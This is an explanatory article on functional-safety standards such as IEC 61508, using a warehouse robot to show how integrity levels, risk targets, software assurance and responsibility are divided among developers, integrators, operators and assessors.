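# Safety standards for software in safety-critical systems and how they assign responsibility for failures

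## What the standards cover and what "responsibility" means in them

Functional-safety standards set out how organisations should specify, build, check and run the control and protection systems that keep machinery, vehicles and industrial plant from hurting people. IEC 61508 is the general standard. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national committees, published the current edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, in 2010. It applies to any device with a safety function, from a relay circuit to a networked computer. IEC intended it as a base for committees writing standards for a single industry, and for direct use by firms in industries with no standard of their own.

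Several firms usually share the work on a safety-critical system. One makes a sensor, another builds a machine around it, and a third runs the machine for years after the other two have moved on to new products. If the machine injures somebody, the question "who was responsible?" can have at least five meanings, and IEC 61508 settles it for only some of them.

### Functional safety and safety functions

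IEC wrote an introduction to the standard in 2005, and the European committee for electrotechnical standards adopted it unchanged (CENELEC, 2019). It defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. Its example is an electric motor that can overheat. A sensor in the windings that cuts the power in time provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation may protect against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it works without sensing anything or acting.

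A safety function is a specific action that brings equipment into a safe state or keeps it there. Its specification must state what the function does and how likely it must be to work when needed, which engineers call safety integrity. CENELEC's text gives the example of a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker lifts to clean the machine. A hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways the equipment could hurt someone, might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm and that the blade must stop within one second. Those two figures describe the function. An assessment of the risk determines how often the interlock may fail.

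The example from here on is a mobile robot that carries goods through a warehouse where people also walk. A laser scanner at the front sweeps a beam across the space ahead and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. When something enters a set zone in front of the robot, the scanner switches off an output signal, a safety controller cuts the drive power, and the brakes stop the robot. Stopping for a person is the safety function, and standing still is the safe state. The stop does not rely on the software that plans the robot's route, which may be far more complicated. The stop could instead depend on a camera and a detector that its maker has trained on pictures of people. That case is harder for the standards because nobody writes down the rules such a detector uses to recognise a person.

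IEC's Part 4 (2010), which collects the standard's definitions, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a particular context, given society's current values, so somebody has to make a partly social judgement about what is tolerable. A safe state may also exist only while control continues. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot simply stop as a warehouse robot can.

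The standard does not cover hazards from the electrical equipment itself, such as electric shock, and it treats the human side of design only lightly, even though a person can be part of a safety-related system. Analysts must consider malicious acts when they look for hazards, but other standards cover the precautions against intruders. These exclusions matter less for the division of responsibility than a remark in CENELEC's text that nobody can judge safety, or functional safety, without considering the whole system and its surroundings. The maker of the laser scanner therefore cannot declare the robot safe, however good the scanner is.

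### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508 is based on a distinction between two kinds of failure. A draft of the first edition (IEC, 1997) defined a random hardware failure as one that occurs at a random time and results from physical degradation. For example, the scanner's laser might fade, or a relay contact might weld shut. Nobody can predict when a particular unit will fail, but across many units such failures occur at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can use in calculations.

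A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause that can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documents, so replacing a part with an identical one usually doesn't help. If the scanner's software misreads a certain pattern of reflections, every scanner with that software will misread that pattern every time. The ILO Encyclopaedia, the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational safety, lists typical triggers: a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition, wrong or incomplete data from sensors or the people who enter it, and a poor interface. All software failures are systematic, because software does not wear out. The 1997 draft adds that software can only be modified, not maintained.

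Sources differ on whether human error counts as random or systematic failure. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in the drilling industry's glossary, quotes a technical report on reliability from the International Organization for Standardization that counts slips by tired or inattentive people as random. IEC's draft reserves "random" for hardware and lists human error among the causes of systematic failure. A firm that classes a slip as random can assign it a rate and allow for it, but if the same slip counts as systematic, somebody has to find out what in the procedure or the design let it happen.

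The distinction matters for responsibility in another way, because a systematic failure normally results from work that somebody did wrongly or left undone, such as a requirement that missed a case or a setting nobody checked. A random failure may have no such cause, although it can still reveal a skipped inspection. IEC acknowledges in the 2010 edition that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified, but it allows a firm to treat the target for a safety function as achieved if the firm has met all the standard's requirements. This is a convention about what counts as evidence, and whether it is a good one depends on how well the required work prevents mistakes.

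### Integrity levels and the lifecycle

IEC defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), from SIL 1, the least demanding, to SIL 4, the most demanding. Each level has a numerical failure target. IEC leaves the committees and firms that know the application to decide which SIL a particular function needs, and it does not impose a method for deciding.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, which for the robot means everything from the scanner to the brakes. Components have a separate grade, called systematic capability, which also runs from 1 to 4. It expresses confidence that a component is free enough of systematic faults for use in functions up to the matching SIL. People in the trade often confuse the two. "SIL 2 sensor" in a catalogue can properly mean only that the sensor is suitable for a SIL 2 function. The draft third edition that CENELEC circulated in 2025 includes a note that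 applying the standard to part of a safety function does not give that part a final SIL.

The safety lifecycle is the sequence of work that a safety-related system needs between the first idea and the scrapyard. In the second edition it has sixteen phases, which in plain words are these:

1. Understand the equipment and its surroundings.
2. Fix the boundary of what the analysis will cover.
3. Find the hazards and estimate the risks.
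4. State which safety functions the installation needs and how dependable each must be.
5. Share those requirements out among the safety-related systems and other protective measures.
6. Plan operation and maintenance.
7. Plan the validation, which is the final check against the safety requirements.
8. Plan installation and commissioning.
9. Write detailed safety requirements for the electrical, electronic or programmable system.
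10. Design and build that system, including its software.
11. Specify and build the other protective measures, such as barriers.
12. Install and commission everything.
13. Carry out the validation.
14. Operate, maintain and repair the system.
15. Modify it when needs change.
16. Take it out of service and dispose of it.

Two further activities accompany the phases. Verification checks the output of each phase against what that phase was supposed to deliver, and functional safety assessment is an independent judgement of whether safety has been achieved. The documents from each phase must contain enough information for the people who carry out later phases, but IEC notes that each party need hold only the information required for its own activities. A warehouse company can therefore run a fleet of robots and comply with the standard without having seen the evidence behind the scanner's software.

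### The family of standards and the coming third edition

Firms generally follow their own industry's standard if there is one, as the tool supplier Validas explains in *What Is IEC 61508?*, and otherwise use IEC 61508. IEC 61511 covers process plants such as refineries, and IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) brings together the standard's current parts. ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems of cars and other road vehicles. DO-178C covers aircraft software; it developed from earlier aviation documents and draws little on IEC 61508. EN 50716 covers railway software and has replaced EN 50128, which much of the literature still mentions. IEC 62304 sets out how to develop and maintain medical-device software.

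The second edition of IEC 61508, published on 30 April 2010, is still in force, but a third is close. Voting on the final draft closed on 13 November 2026, according to the catalogue entries for IEC's new Part 1 (2026), on general requirements, and IEC's new Part 3 (2026), on software. Both entries still listed the documents as in development in mid-November, and there was no sign of a published edition by early December. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date. The association nominates members to the British committee that works on the standard, so its estimate deserves some weight, but the page also dates the first formal vote on the draft to early 2026, a year after voting on Part 1 actually opened.

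The core of the standard is unchanged. IEC's list of changes to Part 1 includes more detailed requirements for people's competence, new requirements for how independent the checkers must be, a clearer separation of SIL from systematic capability, and a clarification of how the scope treats artificial intelligence.

### The four parties

IEC 61508 is organised by phases of work, and firms decide who does each phase. In practice, four parties are usually involved. The developer designs and supplies a component, including its software. The integrator combines components into the complete safety-related system. The operator is the organisation that owns or runs the system in service (a person at the controls is called a human supervisor or a driver). The assessor judges whether the others have achieved functional safety. It may be a person, a department or an outside organisation, but it must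 be independent of the work it assesses.

For the warehouse robot, the developer is the firm that makes the laser scanner. The integrator builds the scanner, controller and brakes into a robot and sets it up for a particular building. The operator is the warehouse company. An outside testing firm might be the assessor.

The texts of the standards reflect these roles. In the software part, IEC (2010) sets requirements for the information that must go to the integrating organisation, for the information the user needs to operate and maintain the system, and for whoever later modifies the software. The American standard for industrial mobile robots, R15.08, goes further and gives each stage its own volume. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), Part 1 addresses the robot's manufacturer, Part 2 covers adapting robots to an application and deploying them on a site, and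 Part 3 sets out the user's responsibilities. Part 3, A3's *American National Standard for Industrial Mobile Robots* (2026), came out in April 2026, six years after Part 1.

Real projects don't always divide neatly into four roles. Different companies often build the robot and install it in the warehouse. The robot builder is then an integrator when it buys the scanner and a developer when it sells the robot. One company can also hold two roles at once, as a warehouse group does when it designs its own robots.

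### Five senses of "responsible"

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of responsibility, taken from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart: causing something, having the duties of a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. For safety standards, it helps to split the role sense in two, making five senses in total, because the person who does a job and the person who must answer for it are often different people.

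Suppose the warehouse company asks for faster robots. A faster robot needs more room to stop, so the scanner's zone has to grow. The integrator's technician raises the speed but leaves the zone as it was, and a robot hits a worker who steps out from behind a rack.

Resetting the zone was the technician's task. She had that responsibility before anything went wrong, and would have had it if nothing ever did. Her firm's safety manager was accountable for the result: he never touches a scanner, but he has to be able to show that the zones are right, and handing the job to the technician did not relieve him of that. (Porter and colleagues use "accountability" differently, for being open to moral sanction, which belongs under blame here.)

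Causing the harm is a wider and more neutral sense of responsibility. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. The short zone, the higher speed and the worker's step into the aisle were together enough to cause the injury, but would not have been if any one of them had been missing. The worker is therefore among the causes of her own injury, which does not imply that she was at fault. A cause can also be an event, such as an oil spill on the floor, rather than a person or an organisation.

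Whether the technician deserves blame depends on facts that the causal account leaves out. She probably does if she knew about the zone and skipped the job to finish early, but probably not if the figure in the manual was wrong. Finally, somebody may legally owe compensation or a penalty. The integrator might have to pay the injured worker even if no individual behaved badly, because the law can hold a firm liable for its products or its staff.

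IEC 61508 assigns responsibility only in the first two senses. Its rules on managing functional safety require each organisation with a share in the lifecycle to appoint someone to take overall responsibility for that share, and almost all the remaining requirements are tasks. Good records from those tasks help an investigator find causes, and a court may look at the standard when deciding whether a firm took enough care, but the standard has no rule for allotting blame or damages.

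Responsibility can also be assigned badly. Porter and colleagues propose that a role-responsibility should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable with the person's capabilities and support, and free of conflict with their other duties. As an example of an unachievable responsibility, they describe expecting a human to take over an autonomous vehicle instantaneously. Similarly, a warehouse company can't follow instructions to keep people out of the robots' aisles if its staff have to pick goods from those aisles.

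### Voluntary rules

Even the tasks are binding only when a law or contract refers to them. IEC describes its publications as recommendations, and an extract from its guidance in Omron's *What Is The International Status Of IEC 61508?* calls national adoption "entirely voluntary". If the warehouse company's purchase agreement requires a robot that complies with IEC 61508, an integrator that skips a phase has broken the agreement, even if nobody gets hurt.

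European law gives some standards legal weight without making them compulsory. Following a "harmonised" standard creates a legal presumption that a product meets the corresponding requirements of an EU law. The European version of IEC 61508 is not harmonised, according to the safety-equipment maker Pilz. A related standard for machinery, IEC 62061, was harmonised under the EU's Machinery Directive, but according to Omron's *Is Application Of IEC 61508 Compulsory Under Any EC Directive?*, manufacturers could still meet the requirements in other ways. In commercial practice, testing organisations such as Germany's TÜVs frequently assess components, which the trade sometimes calls safety certification, according to the consultancy Gofore (2025).

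IEC does not attest that any product conforms, and it accepts no responsibility for the certification bodies that do. The foreword to IEC 61508 states that IEC "cannot be held responsible for the way in which [its publications] are used" and excludes liability for injury, damage or costs that arise from relying on them. If the scanner's developer, the integrator and the warehouse company all follow the standard fully and the robot still hits a worker, the worker's claim will therefore have to be against one of them or the assessor.

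## Setting the risk target and dividing it among the parts

The first phases of the safety lifecycle produce a list of safety functions, a limit on how often each may fail, and a decision about which equipment or people will perform each one. Everyone involved in the later phases works to those results. A developer can build a scanner exactly to its specification and still supply part of an unsafe robot if someone set the failure limit wrongly before the scanner was chosen.

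Firms decide in their contracts who does this work, and The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Roles & Responsibilities* (2022) has template tables they can use. The tables cover process-plant projects in which an operator (the "end user") hires an integrator (the engineering contractor) to design and build nearly everything. The integrator may hire a functional safety consultant and a subcontractor that builds safety equipment to other people's specifications. For most activities, the template makes one party responsible for getting the work done and another accountable for it. The accountable party makes the final decision on whether the result is acceptable.

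| Activity | Does the work | Approves the result |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the roles among the firms | Operator | Integrator |
| Fix the scope of the analysis | Integrator | Operator |
| Define tolerable risk | Integrator | Operator |
| Identify hazards | Integrator | No approver marked |
| Allocate requirements and make the first risk calculations | Consultant | Integrator |
| Write the safety requirements specification | Consultant | Integrator |
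| Assess tasks that people must perform | Consultant | Integrator |

The 61508 Association describes the operator as ultimately accountable for most functional safety decisions, but in the last three rows the operator only comments. If the integrator hires no consultant, it also does the consultant's work and so approves its own output. The association presents the template as a starting point to reconsider on each project. A warehouse company that copied it unchanged would approve the level of risk it was prepared to accept but have no final say over the requirements meant to achieve that level.

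### Finding the hazards

The integrator first draws a boundary around the equipment to be analysed. Lundteigen (2026), in the Norwegian university course text *Functional Safety*, warns against cutting equipment into pieces too small to show how they interact. A ship's propeller, for example, needs studying together with the engine. An analysis of the robot that leaves out the warehouse racks will miss the worker who steps out from behind one. The integrator leaves safety systems outside the boundary at this stage to find out how dangerous the robot would be without them.

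A common technique is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A facilitator brings together people who know the equipment's design, operation and maintenance. They go through it section by section, combining a property such as flow or pressure with a guideword such as "no", "more" or "reverse". Each combination suggests a way operation could depart from the plan, and the group records its causes, consequences, existing safeguards and who will follow it up. For the robot, applying "more" to stopping distance might lead the group to consider a wet floor or an overloaded shelf, and applying "other than" to a person's posture might lead them to consider somebody kneeling to reach the lowest rack.

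In the template, the integrator leads this work, and the operator attends and comments. The integrator chooses an independent chair, subject to the operator's consent. The outputs include a list of hazards that the group considered and dismissed, with reasons. If a robot later hits a kneeling picker, that list is the only way to tell whether the group judged the situation safe or never thought of it.

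The subcontractor that builds the safety equipment has no direct role in identifying hazards or in the first allocation. The maker of a catalogue scanner is even further removed from this work, since it may have finished the product years before anyone planned the warehouse. The engineers who know best what the scanner fails to detect may therefore be absent when the group asks what could go wrong.

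### Deciding how much risk to tolerate

IEC provides methods for deriving a SIL from a tolerable risk, but does not give a figure for the risk itself. Under Part 5 of the standard, the tolerable frequency of a hazardous event depends on national law and on criteria set by the user organisation. The parties should also consider regulators' guidelines, industry standards, expert advice and their own discussions. IEC considers the views of the people exposed to the hazard an important factor.

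Those people have no entry of their own in the role tables, which cover six kinds of organisation, so the warehouse staff's views will be considered only if the operator raises them. Within the operator's firm, the decision belongs at the top. The 61508 Association's *The 61508 Directors Hymn sheet* (2023) makes the board responsible for a policy requiring risk targets to be appropriate and to match what the company has agreed elsewhere, such as in safety reports to a regulator.

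National law can narrow the choice of target. In Britain, those who create risks through work are responsible for protecting workers and the public from the consequences, according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety there, published a framework in 2001 that industry still uses. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) summarises its limits. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 is intolerable for a worker, as is one above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth.

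The limits apply to all of a person's risks added together, whereas a project team needs a target for one hazard on one machine. Stanley and colleagues, who are risk consultants, find that companies often justify their risk criteria poorly and apply them wrongly. The risk that one person can tolerate does not depend on how many others share it, yet some analysts tighten a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million when ten people are exposed. Accidents that could kill many people at once need a separate measure that accounts for the number of deaths. For individual risk, IEC suggests either adding up the risks from everything that threatens the most exposed person or giving each safety function a percentage of that person's total.

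Suppose, for illustration, that the parties settle on one death per 100,000 robot-years. Each worker's risk then depends on the site. Fifty robots would cause an average of 0.0005 deaths a year. Spread evenly over 100 workers, that is a yearly risk of 1 in 200,000 each. If only five pickers share the aisles with the robots, it is 1 in 10,000 each, a tenth of the British limit on a worker's risk from a single hazard. The integrator can't calculate this risk without the operator's staffing figures.

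In Britain the firm would also have to ask whether it could reasonably do more. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major-hazard sites and has since been withdrawn by HSE, shows one way to compare a precaution's cost with its benefit. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggested limit on cost of 10 times the benefit. If a second scanner removed nine-tenths of the robot's risk for ten years, it would prevent 0.00009 deaths, a benefit worth about £150. Even at the suggested limit, the firm could refuse to spend more than about £1,500. HSE also expected firms to follow authoritative good practice whatever their risk estimates, so this calculation would not justify omitting a precaution that is normal in the industry.

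### Turning the risk into an integrity level

IEC sets numerical SIL targets in two ways, depending on how often the function has to act. For a low-demand function, which has to act no more than once a year, the target is the average probability that it fails when needed. For functions that act more often, or continuously, the target is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high demand or continuous) |
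|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each range includes its lower limit but not its upper one. The lower limits for SIL 4 are the best figures IEC lets anyone claim for a single safety-related system. Lundteigen notes that some industries rule out SIL 4 as unrealistic, although many railway signalling functions meet it.

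The two measures suit different situations. If a function acts only once in several years, its failure can go unnoticed for months, so the relevant measure is the chance that it works when needed. People cross the robot's path many times a day. If its stopping function fails, the robot will miss a stop almost at once, so the rate of missed stops is practically the same as the rate of dangerous failures.

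With the illustrative target of one death per 100,000 robot-years, and a further assumption that a missed stop kills somebody 1 time in 100, the calculation is:

- tolerable missed stops = 10⁻⁵ deaths per robot-year ÷ 10⁻² deaths per missed stop = 10⁻³ per robot-year, or one in 1,000 years;
- tolerable dangerous failures = 10⁻³ ÷ 8,760 hours of continuous running = about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

This falls in the SIL 2 range, but very close to SIL 3. A stopping function with 9 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour would also meet the SIL 2 target but would cause about eight times as many deaths as the parties had agreed to tolerate, so the specification needs to state the figure as well as the grade. The grade is also sensitive to the inputs. If a missed stop killed someone 1 time in 50, the limit would be 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is SIL 3.

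The calculation also assumes that the first missed stop reveals the fault and that somebody then takes the robot out of service. But workers might jump clear and carry on. If a faulty robot missed ten stops before anyone reported it, each fault would be roughly ten times as likely to kill, and the limit would drop to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, well into SIL 3. So SIL 2 is enough only if workers report near misses, and the warehouse company has to make sure they do.

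Keeping most people out of the aisles would help less than one might expect, because even if encounters fell from fifty a day to five, a failed stopping function would still endanger the next person in a robot's path. Slowing the robots down would help because fewer collisions would be fatal. A self-test would also help if it detected the fault before the next encounter.

### Dividing the target and writing it down

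Allocation divides the necessary risk reduction among safety functions and other measures. Lundteigen gives the example of a pressurised tank whose outlet valve closes unexpectedly once a year. The parties want no more than one dangerous over-pressure in 1,000 years, so protection has to reduce the frequency by a factor of 1,000. A mechanical relief valve that fails 1 time in 10 provides a factor of 10. An electronic shutdown function has to provide the remaining factor of 100, so it can fail at most 1 time in 100. That probability lies on the border between two grades, and Lundteigen assigns the stricter one, SIL 2.

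Multiplying the factors is valid only if the protections fail independently. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (Jahanian, 2025) explains that each protection must be independent of the others and of the initiating event. If the shutdown function reads the same pressure sensor as the control system, and that sensor caused the valve to close, the shutdown function may not reduce the risk by the assumed factor of 100. Analysts then need a method such as a fault tree, which can represent shared causes of failure.

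Within a single safety function, the failure rates of the parts are added instead, because every part of the chain has to work. The robot's integrator might allow 4 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the scanner, 10⁻⁸ for the controller and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for the drive cut-off and brakes, which together just meet the target of 10⁻⁷. If three suppliers each provided a part rated at 10⁻⁷, every part would meet the target on its own, but the robot would miss stops more than two and a half times as often as the parties had agreed.

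This arithmetic works only for random hardware failures. For the scanner's software, the integrator asks the developer for a grade of systematic capability instead of a share of the 10⁻⁷. IEC points out that duplicating hardware does little against software errors, so adding a second, identical scanner would not help much, because it would contain the same mistakes.

The safety requirements specification records these decisions in one document for the designers, and the parties must keep it up to date throughout the system's life. According to Lundteigen, the contents required by IEC 61511, the process-industry standard, include the safe state, the assumed sources and rate of demands, the response time, the interval between tests, the rules for restarting and for bypassing the function, and the environmental extremes. For the robot, the consultant would have to write down how small an object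 the scanner must detect, at what height and distance, how quickly the robot must stop from full speed with its heaviest load, and what happens when the scanner's window is dirty. If the consultant forgets the dirty window, the designers have no reason to provide for it. Poor specifications account for a large share of control-system accidents.

A low failure rate can't make up for a bad choice at this stage, because, as Lundteigen puts it, a perfectly reliable device that is unfit for its purpose will not be safe. For example, a scanner that sweeps at ankle height might meet every numerical target and still miss a worker leaning down from the rack above.

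### Counting on people to act

Allocation can also assign part of the risk reduction to a person. IEC's example is someone who reads a display and takes a safety action. Each such assignment lowers the risk reduction required of the equipment, which saves the developer or integrator money but gives a duty to someone who may not know about the calculation.

Car makers do this through the "controllability" rating in ISO 26262. That standard has its own four grades, from A to D, with D the most demanding. Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management. To assign a grade, analysts rate how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and whether the driver or others could avoid it. A hazard is simply controllable if at least 99% of drivers could usually avoid the harm, and normally controllable if at least 90% could. Jahanian describes a similar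 parameter, the possibility of failing to avoid the hazard, in the risk graphs that other industries use.

A lane-keeping system might steer the wrong way at motorway speed. The crash could be fatal, and cars are often on motorways, so severity and exposure both get the highest rating. If fewer than 90% of drivers could hold the car in its lane, the requirement is grade D. If the designers limit the steering force so that 99% could overpower it, the requirement drops to grade B.

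The limit on steering force is an improvement, but the 99% figure needs evidence from trials with drivers who are not expecting the fault. Even a trial in which every driver copes needs 29 drivers to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all drivers would cope, and 299 to show that at least 99% would. The drivers in the trial also have to resemble the people who will buy the car, including the old and the tired. If a car maker assumes 99% and the true figure is 80%, drivers will fail to correct 20 malfunctions in every 100 instead of 1, in a system built to the lower grade. An investigator may then record driver error, although nobody had good reason to expect the driver to cope. When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it also relied on untested assumptions about how pilots would react.

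In process plants, the credit usually goes to a human supervisor who answers an alarm, and analysts commonly assume that the supervisor fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10. Adding such an alarm to the pressurised tank would reduce the risk by a factor of 10. The electronic shutdown would then need to reduce it by a factor of only 10 instead of 100, so its grade would fall from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

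The supervisor may miss more alarms than the analysts assumed. If the supervisor misses 1 in 2, the tank would over-pressurise once in 200 years instead of once in 1,000. The alarm may also never sound. Lundteigen credits an ordinary control system with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, and gives it no credit if the control system itself started the event. An alarm that passes through that system can hardly be given more credit. If the fault that closed the valve also silences the alarm, the supervisor provides no protection, and the tank over-pressurises once in 100 years.

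Anyone who counts an operator's response to an alarm as risk reduction should first show that the alarm is independent of the initiating fault, that the operator has enough time to act, and that the right action is obvious. Drills should also show that staff can take that action in time with as many other alarms going off as they would face in a real emergency. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, the supervisors had to deal with 275 alarms in the eleven minutes before an explosion.

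IEC 61508 gives analysts little help in checking such credits. Even the third edition adds human factors requirements only to the hazard and risk analysis, with references to outside guidance. Under the role tables, the consultant assesses the human tasks and the integrator approves the assessment. The operator, which employs the supervisors and knows how many work at night, is only asked to comment.

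The robot's calculation may contain a credit of the same kind. A missed stop may kill only 1 time in 100 partly because people usually get out of the way. If the integrator took that figure from daytime trials with alert staff, and the night shift wears headphones, the true figure might be 1 in 20. The stopping function would then need to meet a limit of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, which is SIL 3. Robots built to the original target would kill five times as often as the parties had agreed.

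## Developing the software and claiming that it is dependable enough

The developer can supply a failure rate for the scanner's hardware, but for the software it supplies records of careful work and a grade of systematic capability that depends on those records. Part 3 of IEC 61508 specifies the work. Specialists have disagreed for more than thirty years about whether such work can justify a claim about failures per hour.

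### The developer's work

The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for developers and assessors, turns Part 3 into a list of checks. Developers begin with a software safety requirements specification. The scanner's specification might require the software to switch off the output within 80 milliseconds of something at least 70 mm wide entering the zone. The specification must also cover start-up, maintenance and foreseeable abnormal conditions, and how the software detects faults in itself and its hardware. The engineers who will write the software review the specification and settle any disagreement about the SIL before they start. Assessors look closely at requirements that the firm has rewritten many times, because it's possible that nobody understood them properly.

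The architecture divides the software into parts and determines how they detect and survive faults. In the scanner, one part might turn reflections into distances, another might compare the distances with the zone, and a third might monitor the other two. The developer should keep the safety-related part as small as practical. If the scanner also sends distances to the robot's navigation computer, the code that sends them counts as safety-related too, unless the developer can show that it cannot interfere with the stop by overwriting memory or taking up processor time. Module design then specifies each small unit of code and its tests.

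The engineers write the code in a subset of a programming language that leaves out its more error-prone features. Code review is compulsory at every SIL. An automatic checker first removes trivial mistakes, and then people read the code. This review ranges from a reading by one colleague to a formal inspection by a group, in which the author may only introduce the code.

Engineers test single modules first, then modules working together, then the software on its real hardware. Finally, they validate the finished product against the safety requirements. They specify the module and integration tests during design, so that the tests check what the code should do rather than what it happens to do. They must also be able to trace the 80-millisecond requirement forward to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace any piece of code back to a requirement. If a requirement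 can't be traced to a test, there is a gap in the testing. When somebody changes a module, these links help engineers find which other modules and tests to recheck.

### Choosing the techniques

Annexes to Part 3 list techniques for each phase, such as measuring how much of the code the tests exercise, and grade them by SIL. "HR" (highly recommended) means that a developer who leaves the technique out must explain why. "R" (recommended) is weaker, and a dash means no recommendation either way. "NR" (not recommended) means that a developer must justify using the technique.

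| Tests should exercise every | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Condition (MC/DC) | R | R | R | HR |

Suppose the scanner's code switches off the output if something is in the zone or a self-test has failed. One test with a person in the zone runs the statement that switches off the output. Covering both branches requires a second test, with an empty zone and a healthy scanner, in which the output stays on. Neither test checks whether a failed self-test stops the robot when the zone is empty. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests in which each condition changes the outcome by itself, so the engineers have to add a third test for that case. Under this table, they can omit the third test at SIL 2, although tests based on the requirements should include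 it. Even complete coverage can't reveal a forgotten requirement, because there is no code for the tests to run.

The row for "artificial intelligence – fault correction", for example, has a dash at SIL 1 and NR at the other three levels. It covers software that uses AI to correct faults while it runs, not engineers' use of AI to write code.

Two firms can apply the same technique with very different care. Annex C of Part 3 therefore describes three levels of rigour:

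- R1 has no objective criteria for success, or only limited ones. Engineers might choose the tests by judgement.
- R2 has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as measured test coverage.
- R3 uses systematic reasoning to show that the software has the required property, as in a mathematical proof.

The annex suggests, but does not require, R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 for SIL 3 where available, and the highest available level for SIL 4. The developer of the robot's SIL 2 stop can therefore rely largely on its engineers' judgement of what is enough, except where a table sets a measurable criterion, such as statement coverage.

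DO-178C, the aviation standard, sets objectives instead of prescribing techniques. It has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software whose failure would not affect safety. Level A software has to meet 71 objectives, level B 69, level C 62, level D 26 and level E none. The developer largely chooses how to meet an objective, such as showing that the code satisfies its detailed requirements, but the standard fixes some criteria, including modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) at level A and statement coverage at level C. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes a warning in DO-178C that meeting a level does not give the software a failure rate. An aircraft maker therefore can't enter a failure rate for level A software in its safety calculations.

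### From good practice to a failure target

IEC does allow a claim about a number. Its argument, with the robot's figures filled in, runs as follows:

1. Software failures are systematic, so nobody can in general give them a probability.
2. The stopping function still has a numerical target of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, and a missed stop is just as dangerous if the software causes it.
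3. IEC has requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults, which become stricter as the SIL rises.
4. Industry's practical experience and judgement support those requirements.
5. If the firms have met all the requirements, they can therefore consider the target achieved.

IEC acknowledges the reliance on experience and judgement in the introduction to its draft third edition. But the conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that software developed this way fails rarely enough. The integrator gave 10⁻⁷ of the robot's budget of 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to random hardware failures, which leaves the software about 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in more than 11,000 years. Nobody has measured whether the scanner's software fails that rarely, and the integrator only asks the developer for a systematic capability of 2.

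### Why testing cannot settle it

The obvious alternative is to test the finished software until the number is beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose each test puts the software in a realistic situation, and it fails each time with probability *p*, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true failure probability is below *p*, the developer needs enough passes that software as bad as *p* would have had only a 5% chance of achieving them:

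- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05;
- *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*);
- *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

Supporting a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. The same calculation gave the 29 and 299 drivers needed to support a car maker's controllability ratings. For software that runs continuously, the number of failure-free hours the developer needs is 3 divided by the claimed hourly failure rate.

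| Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one robot | With 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 342 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,200 years | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The last row is IEC's limit for any claim and also a common requirement for critical aircraft systems. A single failure during the trial would mean restarting it or running it for much longer, and a change to the software could have the same effect.

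Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, came to the same conclusion in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a failure rate ten times lower than 10⁻⁹ per hour. Waiting for the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

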